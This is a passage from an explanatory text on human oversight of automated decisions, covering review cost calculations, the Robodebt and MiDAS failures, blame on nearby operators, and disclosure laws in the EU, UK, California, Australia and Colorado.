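Suppose the city wants to catch wrong refusals before they go out. It could rely on the officer, or on a separate automatic check that flags any applicant whose earnings jumped in one month. In either case, the city would hold the refusal and pay one month's support while the office asks for payslips. As before, 100 of 1,000 recommended refusals are wrong, so *p* is 0.1. The officer catches 30 of these and also holds 20 correct refusals. The automatic check catches 80 but holds 270 correct ones. Say a missed error costs $2,000, mostly in rent arrears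 and moving costs for the applicant, and a false alarm costs the city $200.

| | Officer | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (*m*) | 70% | 20% |
| False alarm rate (*f*) | 2.2% | 30% |
| Expected cost per refusal if a false alarm costs $200 | $144 | $94 |
| Expected cost per refusal if a false alarm costs $600 | $152 | $202 |

For the officer in the first case, the calculation is 0.1 × 0.7 × $2,000 + 0.9 × 0.022 × $200, or about $144. The automatic check is the better choice when a false alarm costs $200. If a false alarm costs $600 because the city usually can't recover the month's payment, the officer is better. Compared with the officer, the check prevents 50 misses and adds 250 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only when a miss costs more than five times as much as a false alarm.

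The answer also depends on whose losses count. A wrong refusal might cost the city only $300, since few people appeal. If a false alarm costs $200, a city that counted only its own costs would estimate the cost per refusal at $25 with the officer and $60 with the check, and would choose the officer. An applicant who would bear the other $1,700 has good reason to ask what figure the city used for a wrong refusal.

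The rule treats the officer's miss rate as fixed, but Bainbridge's argument implies that it may rise over years of reliable automation. In the $600 case, the officer would remain the better choice until the miss rate reached 95% (ignoring the cost of the officer's time). The rule also relies on an average, which doesn't show who bears the errors. A check that misses 20 people at random has the same expected cost as one that always misses people whose employers pay in cash. The city could also use both the officer and the check, with the officer reading only the 350 refusals that the check flags, which would take about 58 hours a year.

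### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. When the records didn't match, staff investigated and could ask the person or an employer for payslips. They handled about 20,000 such cases a year. In July 2016 an automated system took over most of this work, and within months it was sending out about 20,000 letters a week.

The calculation often relied on averaging. Suppose someone earned $26,000 working for half a year and then claimed benefits for the other half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, this comes to $1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have been earning the whole time they were on benefits. Averaging is accurate only if earnings were steady, which they often aren't for people who claim benefits for part of a year. Staff had sometimes used averages before, but now the system could raise a debt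 based on an average without anyone looking for better evidence.

The letters asked people to confirm or correct their income online, sometimes for years long past. If they didn't, the system could use the average. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and found that the early letters left out the dedicated helpline's number and did not properly explain the averaging, so a person who trusted the agency's calculation might simply pay.

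Many people recognised that their debts were wrong, and complaints and press coverage grew from late 2016. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients were unlikely to learn of it. The scheme continued for more than two years after the ruling. In November 2019 the government conceded a Federal Court test case brought by Deanna Amato and stopped relying on averaging alone. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that this use of averaging did not comply with the law.

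When a court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. It agreed to refund the money, cancel the outstanding debts and pay A$112 million more, including legal costs. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

Robodebt applied the same error to hundreds of thousands of people. Recipients could detect the error in their own cases, but it took lawyers and a tribunal to establish that the method was unlawful for everyone. A letter stating that no staff member had checked the debt would have helped people judge how far to trust it. Publishing the tribunal's ruling might have helped more by giving them an argument against the debt.

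### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar mistake in accusing people of fraud, a more serious charge. Until October 2013, staff decided whether a claimant had committed fraud. The agency then introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claims with employers' records and could classify a discrepancy as fraud without human involvement. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, so people appeared to have worked in weeks when they had been unemployed.

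MiDAS sent suspected claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped checking once they found work. The questionnaire asked whether they had given false information on purpose, but did not explain why they were suspected. If they did not answer within about ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud. They then had to repay the benefits, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the benefits. Many learned of the decision only when the state took their wages or tax refunds, after the 30-day appeal deadline had passed.

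Claimants' lawyers noticed the pattern, and a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in 2015. That year the agency stopped letting the system decide fraud cases alone. It later reviewed its earlier decisions:

| How the agency had decided | Cases reviewed | Share with a wrong finding of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

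The agency refunded about $21 million by 2017, and the state agreed to a further $20 million settlement in 2022.

The second row shows why bringing a human back into the process shouldn't be treated as a remedy. Staff may have prevented some false accusations, though the difference could also reflect the kinds of cases they handled. A claimant whose letter truthfully mentioned a staff member still had a 44% chance of being falsely accused. The agency's reasons for suspecting fraud would have been more useful to that claimant than knowing a staff member was involved.

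### Who gets the blame

After a failure, people often blame whoever was closest to the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearby human may absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, despite having little control over what happened.

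One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where accounts put much of the blame on the operators. *Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* describes what they were facing. A relief valve had stuck open, but its indicator light showed only that it had received the command to close. Hundreds of alarms lit up with little indication of what had caused what. The crew cut back the emergency cooling water because their training had taught them never to fill the system to its limit, and they didn't realise that water was escaping. Elish's other main example is Air France flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots had to take over in just the sort of situation that Bainbridge had described. (The safety driver in Uber's fatal test-car crash in 2018 is a more recent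 candidate.)

The catalogue also describes a hospital case in which a woman who had given birth died of a morphine overdose delivered by a pump. Nurses had long complained that such pumps were hard to program, and investigators estimated that programming errors had killed between 65 and 650 people in the United States. The lawsuit nevertheless focused on the nurse and the hospital rather than the manufacturer.

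*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) calculates how little a control room worker contributes when responding to an alert that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Checking an empty container costs 750 shekels, and starting to clean a full one costs 5,040. If the worker also thinks the container is empty, the probability that it is empty is 0.99997, so the expected cost is about 750 shekels for checking and 0.15 for cleaning without checking. Following the alert is best even if the worker suspects it is false. Since the worker should always do what the alert indicates, their measured responsibility for the outcome is zero.

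This measures how much a person's judgment can affect the result, but it doesn't determine who has a duty to whom. A manager could still reasonably expect the worker to report repeated false alerts. People also aren't always the ones blamed. Vu and colleagues report that workers tend to blame the technology and overlook their own part, particularly when the technology is highly automated. Elish's argument is most useful as a reason to check what the nearby person could have done before accepting that they were at fault.

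If the rent officer who clicked "approve" had one minute, no payslips and a quota, the statement "an officer approved this decision" points to the person with the least power to prevent the error. The statement should also name whoever set the cut-off and the time limit. Affected people, like the operators Elish describes, can be blamed for failures they had little control over, though this goes beyond Elish's original argument. MiDAS treated silence as evidence of fraud, and Robodebt made recipients disprove the agency's figures.

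### What to disclose about failure

A failure disclosure should begin with known error rates, which depend heavily on which cases are counted. Suppose the rent office's software refuses 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and makes no other mistakes. The city can truthfully call it 99% accurate, but 10% of its refusals are wrong. If 80 of the refused applicants had received two months' wages at once, as the cleaner did, and 60 of them were wrongly refused, the error rate for refusals in that group is 75%. The city should publish all three figures and explain how and when it measured them. If it has never measured them, it should say so.

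The city should also describe its fallback. The FAA wants designers to test automated systems both in normal use and when they fail, and to make sure people can still do the work by hand. In a two-week outage, the city would receive about 385 applications. One officer could decide them in about 64 hours at ten minutes each, but only if that officer still knew how and could get the tax records some other way. Applicants need to know that decisions may be late and that the office has extended their deadlines. The office also has to recognise when an outage is happening. If a broken connection returns a blank income field, the software should stop instead of treating the blank as zero.

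When the city discovers a repeated error, it shouldn't wait for appeals. Over three years, 240 people would have received refusals after a double payment, 180 of them wrongly. If 5% appealed, as in the earlier example, only 9 of the 180 would get their cases reopened. An officer could recheck all 240 files in 40 hours, and the city could write to everyone concerned:

> On 9 May we refused your application for help with rent. Our software had counted two months' wages as one month's income. This error may have affected 240 people over three years. You do not need to appeal. An officer will recalculate your claim by 30 June, and we will pay anything we owe you from the date you applied. If you lost your home or had to borrow money because of our decision, please tell us on the enclosed form. Until we have corrected the software, an officer will decide all claims like yours.

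This letter gives the cleaner less to do, which is an advantage when the mistake was the city's. It would still miss people who have moved and those who never applied because they had heard colleagues were refused. A public notice could reach some of them. Describing the flaw shouldn't help people cheat, as the city may fear, because the fix is to look at payslips, and knowing that doesn't make them easier to forge.

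Correction also has to be technically possible. At the 1992 Olympics, a judge entered 8.7 instead of the intended 9.7 for the Canadian swimmer Sylvie Fréchette. The software did not allow changes, and the referees let the lower score stand. Before promising to recalculate the cleaner's claim, the city should make sure that its officer can edit the March earnings and that the next automatic update from the tax authority won't overwrite the correction.

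## What the law requires people to be told

Several laws require organisations to tell people something about automated decisions. The first three in the table apply only if no human was meaningfully involved, so adding a reviewer can end the duty to inform. The last three also apply when a person decides with a program's help.

| Law | Applies from | What triggers the duty | Who learns what, and when | Does it cover the human role? |
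|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Articles 13 to 15 and 22 | May 2018 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | People whose data the organisation collects, at or soon after collection, and anyone who asks later | Only by implication |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | 5 February 2026 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The person the decision is about, at no fixed time | Only by implication |
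| California's privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | A business makes a significant decision without human involvement | Consumers, before or when the business collects their data, and anyone who asks later | Yes |
| Australian Privacy Principles 1.7 to 1.9 | 10 December 2026 | A program makes a significant decision or does something closely related to making it | Anyone who reads the privacy policy | Only through two separate lists |
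| Colorado's SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | A program's output materially influences a consequential decision | Consumers before use, and the person concerned after an adverse outcome | It covers the program's role |
| EU AI Act, Articles 26(11) and 86 | 2 December 2027 | A high-risk AI system makes a decision about someone or assists in making it | The person concerned, and in more detail on request after an adverse decision | It covers the AI system's role |

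### The GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them.

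A benefits office would usually need a law authorising the automated decision, because it could hardly rely on the consent of someone who needs help with the rent, and a benefit is not normally a contract. The cleaner's right to a human reviewer would therefore depend on what that law provides.

Articles 13 to 15 require an organisation to tell people about any solely automated decision-making of this kind, including "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. It must do this when it collects data from them. If it gets the data elsewhere, as the city gets earnings from the tax authority, it normally has up to a month. People can also ask for the same information at any time.

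The cleaner would probably see the first notice in a privacy statement linked from the application form. The refusal letter could still be two sentences long. Asking for more information might not help in time, because the city normally has a month to answer, or longer if the request is complex, and the cleaner has 30 days to reply to the refusal.

The notice also does not have to mention the right to human intervention, although Article 13 requires it to mention other rights, such as access and correction. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a survey by the Dutch Data Protection Authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had the right to human intervention. The omission doesn't help, though better notices might not change this much, since few people read them.

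A bigger difficulty is that a missing notice may mean that an officer really makes the decision, or that the organisation wrongly believes its reviewers do enough to make a notice unnecessary. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to seem to have made this mistake.

### SCHUFA: when a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA what her score was based on. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that only the lender made decisions.

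The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, rejected this argument in December 2023. It reasoned that:

- "decision" has a broad meaning and can include calculating a probability
- SCHUFA calculated the score automatically
- the score affected the woman significantly, because the German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

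So calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to give someone a contract.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would not have made a decision. The lender couldn't explain the score either, because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. And if a bank employee clicked "refuse", that might take the whole process outside Article 22.

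The judgment does not define "draws strongly". A lender that rejects 98% of people with low scores presumably qualifies, but one that rejects 60% might not, and an applicant cannot know the percentage. The case also concerned two separate companies, whereas the rent office both calculates the 24 and sends the refusal. The natural question for the rent office is whether the officer's review was meaningful, though an officer who nearly always follows the score would still face the objection that the decision draws strongly on it.

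Courts and regulators have since applied Article 22 to credit checks. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled against automated credit scoring indicators in September 2025, and that two months later a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

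### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

The SCHUFA judgment settled who might have to explain a score, but not what the explanation should include. That question reached the Court in an Austrian case. A phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed her creditworthiness automatically. The agency resisted giving details, claiming they were trade secrets.

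In February 2025 the Court held that the agency had to explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would help an ordinary person understand the result. The Court suggested that it might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

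For the cleaner, that could be one sentence: "If we had counted one month's wages for March instead of two, your score would have been 52 instead of 24, and our software would have approved your application." This is more useful than the formula because it shows the cleaner which payslip to send. But it would not reveal that the cut-off was set unusually high, or that the city had never tested the score on people with irregular wages.

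The Court also limited the use of trade secrecy. An organisation that considers the information secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude such information as a rule. So a city whose vendor refused to discuss the score could not just pass on the refusal, but an applicant might wait a long time for a ruling.

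### The Uber case

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained about Uber to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that 171 drivers were behind the complaint. Their objections included how little Uber told them, transfers of their data outside the EU, and software that disconnected them from the platform.

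Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, so the Dutch Data Protection Authority led the investigation and dealt with the complaint in stages. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists a fine of €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and one of €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers. On 17 August 2026, the Dutch authority issued its decision on automated deactivations and fined Uber €824,990,000.

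Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. It also deactivated the accounts of drivers with low customer ratings, at first temporarily and then permanently if the ratings stayed low. The Dutch regulator found what the CNIL called a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

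The regulator found a second violation in what Uber told drivers. *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the decision: "Uber has also violated the right to be informed". A driver who knew that software had flagged a particular route could have sent proof of a closed road, rather than having to guess what to dispute knowing only that the account was blocked.

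Uber denies much of this. According to Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never closed those accounts permanently without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. It called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

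Uber's reply on temporary suspensions seems to address how much harm they did more than whether software imposed them. But a driver who earns €150 a day loses €450 in a three-day suspension, and doesn't get that money back when a human restores the account on the fourth day. On permanent deactivations, the two sides disagree about whether a person reviewed the case, and a court will presumably want to see Uber's records.

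The figure of 126 drivers covers one year out of about five and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per driver, which therefore overstates the amount per affected driver. The regulator based the fine on Uber's turnover. PPC Land calculates that the fine was about 1.85% of the company's 2025 turnover, while the law allows up to 4%.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The appeal could well reduce the fine, since companies sometimes win challenges to large GDPR fines. The European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has stopped the violations. The drivers do not receive the fine, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

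### The proposed change to Article 22

The law behind the Uber decision may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also clarify that they may do so even if a human could have made the decision. This would mainly help companies that rely on the contract exception, because they currently have to argue that automation is "necessary".

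PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have turned out differently under that text. That may be true of the finding on automated decisions, but Uber would still have had to inform its drivers.

The amendment had not become law by early December 2026, so the existing Article 22 still applies. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise in the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes several changes to the GDPR in that position without mentioning Article 22, which fits EDRi's reading but doesn't confirm it. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament also has a position, and Rijo's *EU Council agrees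 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reported on 25 October that Parliament had none.

### Britain's replacement

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The main remaining restrictions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

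The Act itself now contains the test of meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far a decision relies on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. If a solely automated decision is significant, the organisation must give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

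The Act is better for the cleaner than the EU rule in one respect, because the four safeguards apply to public bodies as well as companies. The cleaner wouldn't depend on a separate authorising law for human intervention. The Act also refers to information about decisions "taken in relation to" the person, which seems to call for more than a general line in a privacy notice, but it doesn't specify what the information must include or when the person must get it.

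Ministers can fill in these details by regulation, with Parliament's approval. They can also declare that a particular kind of case does or doesn't have meaningful human involvement. A government that wanted faster benefit decisions could classify a one-minute check as meaningful, and applicants would lose the safeguards even though the check hadn't changed. It could instead declare that such checks aren't meaningful.

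The same Act sets different rules for the police and the intelligence services. The police can sometimes withhold the information, for instance to protect an investigation, if they reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as they reasonably can. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened, even if the officer never opened the file.

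### California's test for human involvement

California's rules apply in similar circumstances to Europe's but require much more detail. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, that use a program's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Significant decisions are those that provide or deny services or opportunities in finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

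A business covered by the rules must give consumers a notice by the time it collects the data. The notice must explain how the system works, including what kinds of data affect the output, whether the output is the only factor and what role the human plays. It must also describe the alternative process for people who opt out. Afterwards, consumers can ask how the system used their information and what it produced.

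The duty to describe the human's role therefore applies only where that role does not meet the test. For example, two mortgage lenders might use the same score. At the first, a clerk forwards the result, and the lender has to disclose this. At the second, a trained underwriter studies each file, and these rules don't require the lender to mention the score or the underwriter. The second lender's customers get a better review but may never learn that software was involved. A lender that wrongly believes its underwriters' review meets the test would also disclose nothing.

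Businesses must normally let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Some tools that only assess how well someone would perform in a job or on a course are exempt, provided they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. A job applicant may therefore learn that a program will make the decision but be unable to avoid it.

### Australia's two lists

Australia's new rules require less detail than California's but apply to many more decisions. From 10 December 2026, an organisation covered by the Privacy Act must add information to its privacy policy if it has arranged for a computer program to use personal information in significant decisions. If the program only advises a human, the rules apply when what it does is "substantially and directly related" to the decision. The OAIC's guidelines interpret this as being a key factor in the human's decision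 and having a direct connection to it. Under the guidelines, human review does not by itself exempt a decision from the rules.

The policy must describe the kinds of personal information the programs use. It must also list separately the kinds of decisions that programs make alone and those where a program only contributes. An agency that worked like the office with the approving officer might write:

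> We use a computer program to recommend decisions on help with rent. It uses your application form and your tax records. An officer makes the final decision.

The third sentence would be optional, since the list already implies it. The other two offices would put their refusals on the first list.

The lists may also put decisions with only nominal human review in the more reassuring category. One of the OAIC's examples of a program contributing to a human decision is an online marketplace program that suspends sellers who are more than 60 days late in paying commission. Staff can reverse a suspension but rarely do, because they consider the program highly accurate. Under the British test, these suspensions would probably count as solely automated, at least if staff review them only afterwards. In another OAIC example, a loan officer almost always follows a risk score. In the EU, the score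 itself might then count as the decision.

People don't receive an individual notice under these rules. The OAIC wants policies to present the information in a way that allows people to challenge decisions, but the cleaner would have to find the policy first and then work out which list applied. Organisations can group similar decisions together and leave out commercially confidential information. (Government agencies that are subject to Australia's freedom of information law also have to publish information about how they make decisions, which can include automated ones.)

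These limits make the policy more useful to journalists, regulators and advice services than to most applicants. A housing charity could read the policies of 50 organisations and see which used software to refuse people. Under a law that exempts decisions with human review, many of them might have published nothing.

### Notices after a refusal in Colorado

Colorado's law, SB 26-189, comes closer to telling people when they need to know. It replaces an earlier AI act that never took effect. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it covers technology that uses personal data to produce an output that helps "make, guide or assist" a consequential decision, if the output materially influences the result. The areas covered include those in California's rules, as well as insurance and public benefits. Small organisations and nonprofits are not exempt.

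The organisation must give clear notice before using such a system, and can do so with a prominent public statement. The more useful duty applies after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or much worse terms, when the organisation must give the person a plain-language description of the decision, including the system's role, and explain their rights.

This would improve the cleaner's letter, which might then say that software compared the tax record with the form and recommended refusal, and explain how to correct the March earnings. The cleaner could not ask for a correction of the 24 itself, because the right to correct covers factual data but not scores or predictions. That rule makes sense when a wrong figure caused the problem, but it is less helpful here because the tax record correctly shows what the employer paid in March and the software misinterpreted it.

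An explanation of the system's role may not reveal what the human did. For example, a refusal letter could include the sentence "Our software recommended refusal", which implies that a person made the decision, but leave out who that person was and what they looked at.

### The EU AI Act and its delay

The EU AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part. Under Article 26(11), an organisation that uses certain high-risk AI systems to make decisions about people, or to assist in making them, must tell those people that it is doing so. These include systems for assessing creditworthiness, choosing job applicants and evaluating eligibility for public benefits. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

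Article 86 adds a right to an explanation for most systems on that list, but only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Someone who believes a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An officer's involvement doesn't remove this right. An honest account of the system's role would usually have to mention the officer too, though the article doesn't specify how much to say about the officer.

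The Act covers a narrower range of technology than the GDPR. Programs that only follow rules written by people generally don't count as AI systems. If the city's staff wrote the formula that produced the 24, the cleaner might have no rights under the Act, but would gain some if the city replaced the formula with a machine-learning model that made the same mistake.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a separate part of the Digital Omnibus has postponed them. Unlike the GDPR amendments, that part is already law. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in May 2026, and the Council adopted the regulation on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). The duty in Article 26(11) now starts on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same classification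 of systems as high-risk, so people will probably have to wait for it too.

### The three offices under each law

To compare the triggers, suppose that every one of these laws covered the city and that its software counted as a high-risk AI system.

| Law | Software decides alone | Officer approves each refusal | Officer looks only after an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR | Must disclose the automated decision | Nothing about automated decisions, if the review is meaningful | Must disclose the automated decision |
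| California | Detailed notice beforehand | No notice, if the officer passes the three-part test | Detailed notice beforehand. The appeal may replace the opt-out. |
| Australia | First list in the privacy policy | Second list in the privacy policy | First list in the privacy policy |
| Colorado | General notice, then a description after the refusal | The same | The same |
| EU AI Act | Notice, then an explanation on request | The same | The same |

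The middle column shows the main weakness of laws that apply only when no human is involved. If the officer's review barely meets the standard, the cleaner loses the notice and gets a check that may miss most errors. This approach does give organisations a reason to hire and train real reviewers, and long notices about every piece of advisory software might make the important ones easy to miss. But it also lets the organisation judge whether its own review is sufficient to avoid informing anyone, and the people who could dispute that judgment may not know it was made.

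Colorado's law and the EU AI Act avoid this problem by focusing on the software's role. They would be more useful to the cleaner if they also required the city to state whether an officer had opened the file and what that officer could change. None of the six requires the city to tell applicants how often officers reverse refusals or how many wrong refusals they miss. The AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to give accuracy figures to the organisations that use them, so the city may already have some of this information when it writes to the cleaner.

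## Missing and misleading statements about human involvement

Even if a law required the city to describe the officer's role, the city might omit the description or give an inaccurate one. It could present a one-minute check as a careful review, or credit software with work that people do. The cleaner would have trouble telling a misleading letter from an accurate one.

### Agencies that don't say

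In October 2025 the OAIC tested how much Australians could find out about automated decisions in their federal government. It identified 64 statutes that allow computer programs to make decisions and 23 agencies with powers under them. It then searched each agency's website, much as a curious member of the public might. The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* gives these results:

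| What the search showed | Agencies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agency disclosed that it automated decisions | 4 | 17% |
| The agency didn't disclose this, but outside sources suggested that it did | 2 | 9% |
| Neither the agency nor outside sources settled the question | 17 | 74% |

The last row doesn't mean that 17 agencies were hiding something. An agency may have the authority to automate decisions and never use it, and the OAIC did not ask the agencies whether they did. Its outside evidence came from a web search for things like news articles and independent reviews, which can easily miss a program. The same search found nothing about one of the four agencies that openly disclosed their automation. (The detailed results also list outside evidence for three of the agencies that didn't disclose, so the 9% may be slightly too low.)

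Nine agencies mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. One of them reported that it was embracing automation and AI to make timelier decisions, but not whether software made any decision alone. Another ten agencies didn't mention the subject. Someone with a claim is therefore left unsure whether these agencies automate decisions. The OAIC recommends that every agency with the authority to automate decisions publish whether it does. An agency that doesn't could say so in one sentence, so that people wouldn't have to guess. The OAIC is also amending its freedom of information guidelines to make clear that agencies should publish this information.

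The four agencies that disclosed their use of automation were the tax office, the welfare agency and the departments for veterans and health. None of the four clearly explained how it used automation, and none of the 23 agencies had published a policy on when to use it.

One regulator stated on its website that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight. The OAIC then found that a program calculated the fees in the regulator's online portal. The statement may well be true, since a fee calculator doesn't need AI, but many readers would conclude that people made all the decisions. If the city's staff wrote the formula that produced the 24, the city could similarly tell the cleaner, "We do not use AI to decide claims."

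Australia's freedom of information law has a rule that might help in such cases. It bars agencies from disadvantaging someone through an unpublished rule or practice if that person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about it. Under a similar rule, the cleaner could argue that they would have sent payslips if the city had published how its software treats a double payment.

### Reviewers as rubber stamps

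Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, describes the human's part in quasi-automation as a "basic rubber-stamping mechanism". One example is software that scans airline booking records and social media data for possible criminals, whom police can then search at the border. In theory, officers may ignore the software's suggestions, but Wagner cites an estimate from the EU's border agency that a guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and doubts that guards have much longer to assess a program's output. Police also use the border searches to calibrate the system, which gives them another reason to follow up every lead.

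This evidence is suggestive at best, because the 12 seconds apply to travellers in general and Wagner's belief that officers follow nearly every lead rests partly on conversations with people who know the field.

In studies Wagner cites, drivers supervising self-driving cars took about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too slow for most emergencies. Wagner argues that the driver is there to reassure the public and to be liable for accidents. So a human who can hardly affect the outcome may still be useful to an organisation, which helps explain why nominal review continues even when it catches few errors.

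### Humanwashing and the missing loop

Organisations often describe such arrangements as having a "human in the loop". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase. They call it humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, when people use such language to make a system look as good as possible without disclosing its downsides.

They trace the loop to control engineering, including work by Sheridan. In a control loop, a sensor sends information to a controller, which sends instructions to a motor or other device, and the sensor then detects the result. A person who watches the readings and adjusts the controller is literally in the loop. For example, the operator of an undersea vehicle moves its mechanical arm, sees on a camera that the arm has missed, and tries again.

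Wilson and colleagues point out that decision systems have no such return path. In the rent office, the tax authority supplies the earnings, the software computes a 24, the officer clicks "approve" and the letter goes out. The officer normally gets no feedback on whether the refusal was right. Even if the cleaner lost their home, the officer would handle the next double payment in the same way.

The phrase "in the loop" is also ambiguous. In everyday use, keeping someone in the loop means informing them, usually without expecting them to act. An officer who receives notice of every refusal but can't reverse any is in the loop in this sense.

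The engineering argument has limits. Appeals can provide feedback if the city tells the officer how they turned out. An officer who can change a decision also has real power over it, even if they never learn what happened next. The missing loop explains why the phrase misleads, but it doesn't show that reviewers are ineffective. Wilson and colleagues rely on work such as Green's study of oversight policies and the pooled experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues for that evidence.

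They suggest asking whether the human helps train the system or make decisions, what effect the human has, and whether there is evidence of that effect. If the human has no evident effect on decisions, they consider the claim likely to be humanwashing. This is a little harsh on a small office that has a good reviewer but no statistics to show it. The term "humanwashing" may also imply more intent to deceive than there is, as with most of the employers in the ICO's study.

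### The reward for nominal review

Wagner criticises laws whose protections no longer apply once a human takes part, as do Wilson and colleagues, who add the example of the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive. The directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. They think this gave companies a reason to describe a system as having a human in the loop without being more specific.

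Suppose the rent office is subject to a law like Britain's, so that if software decides alone, the city must tell applicants this and have a person review the decision on request. Suppose also that 200 of the 1,000 refused applicants ask for a review, and each review takes an officer half an hour.

| Arrangement | Officer's time per year |
|---|---|
| Software decides alone, and an officer handles 200 requests | 100 hours |
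| An officer reviews each refusal for ten minutes | 167 hours |
| An officer clicks through each refusal in one minute, and the city calls this human decision-making | 17 hours |

Nominal review is by far the cheapest, although it probably wouldn't meet the legal test.

However, an office of this size saves only about 83 hours compared with honest automation, or roughly $3,300 at $40 an hour. A fine of $100,000 would outweigh that if the chance of getting caught were above about 3%, so occasional inspections might be enough. A platform that makes millions of decisions has much more to gain. Laws like Colorado's mostly remove this reward because they apply based on what the software does.

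### Nate and Presto: people behind the software

Companies that sell technology can have the opposite incentive, because investors value software that doesn't need staff. In two American cases, companies allegedly presented people's work as automation.

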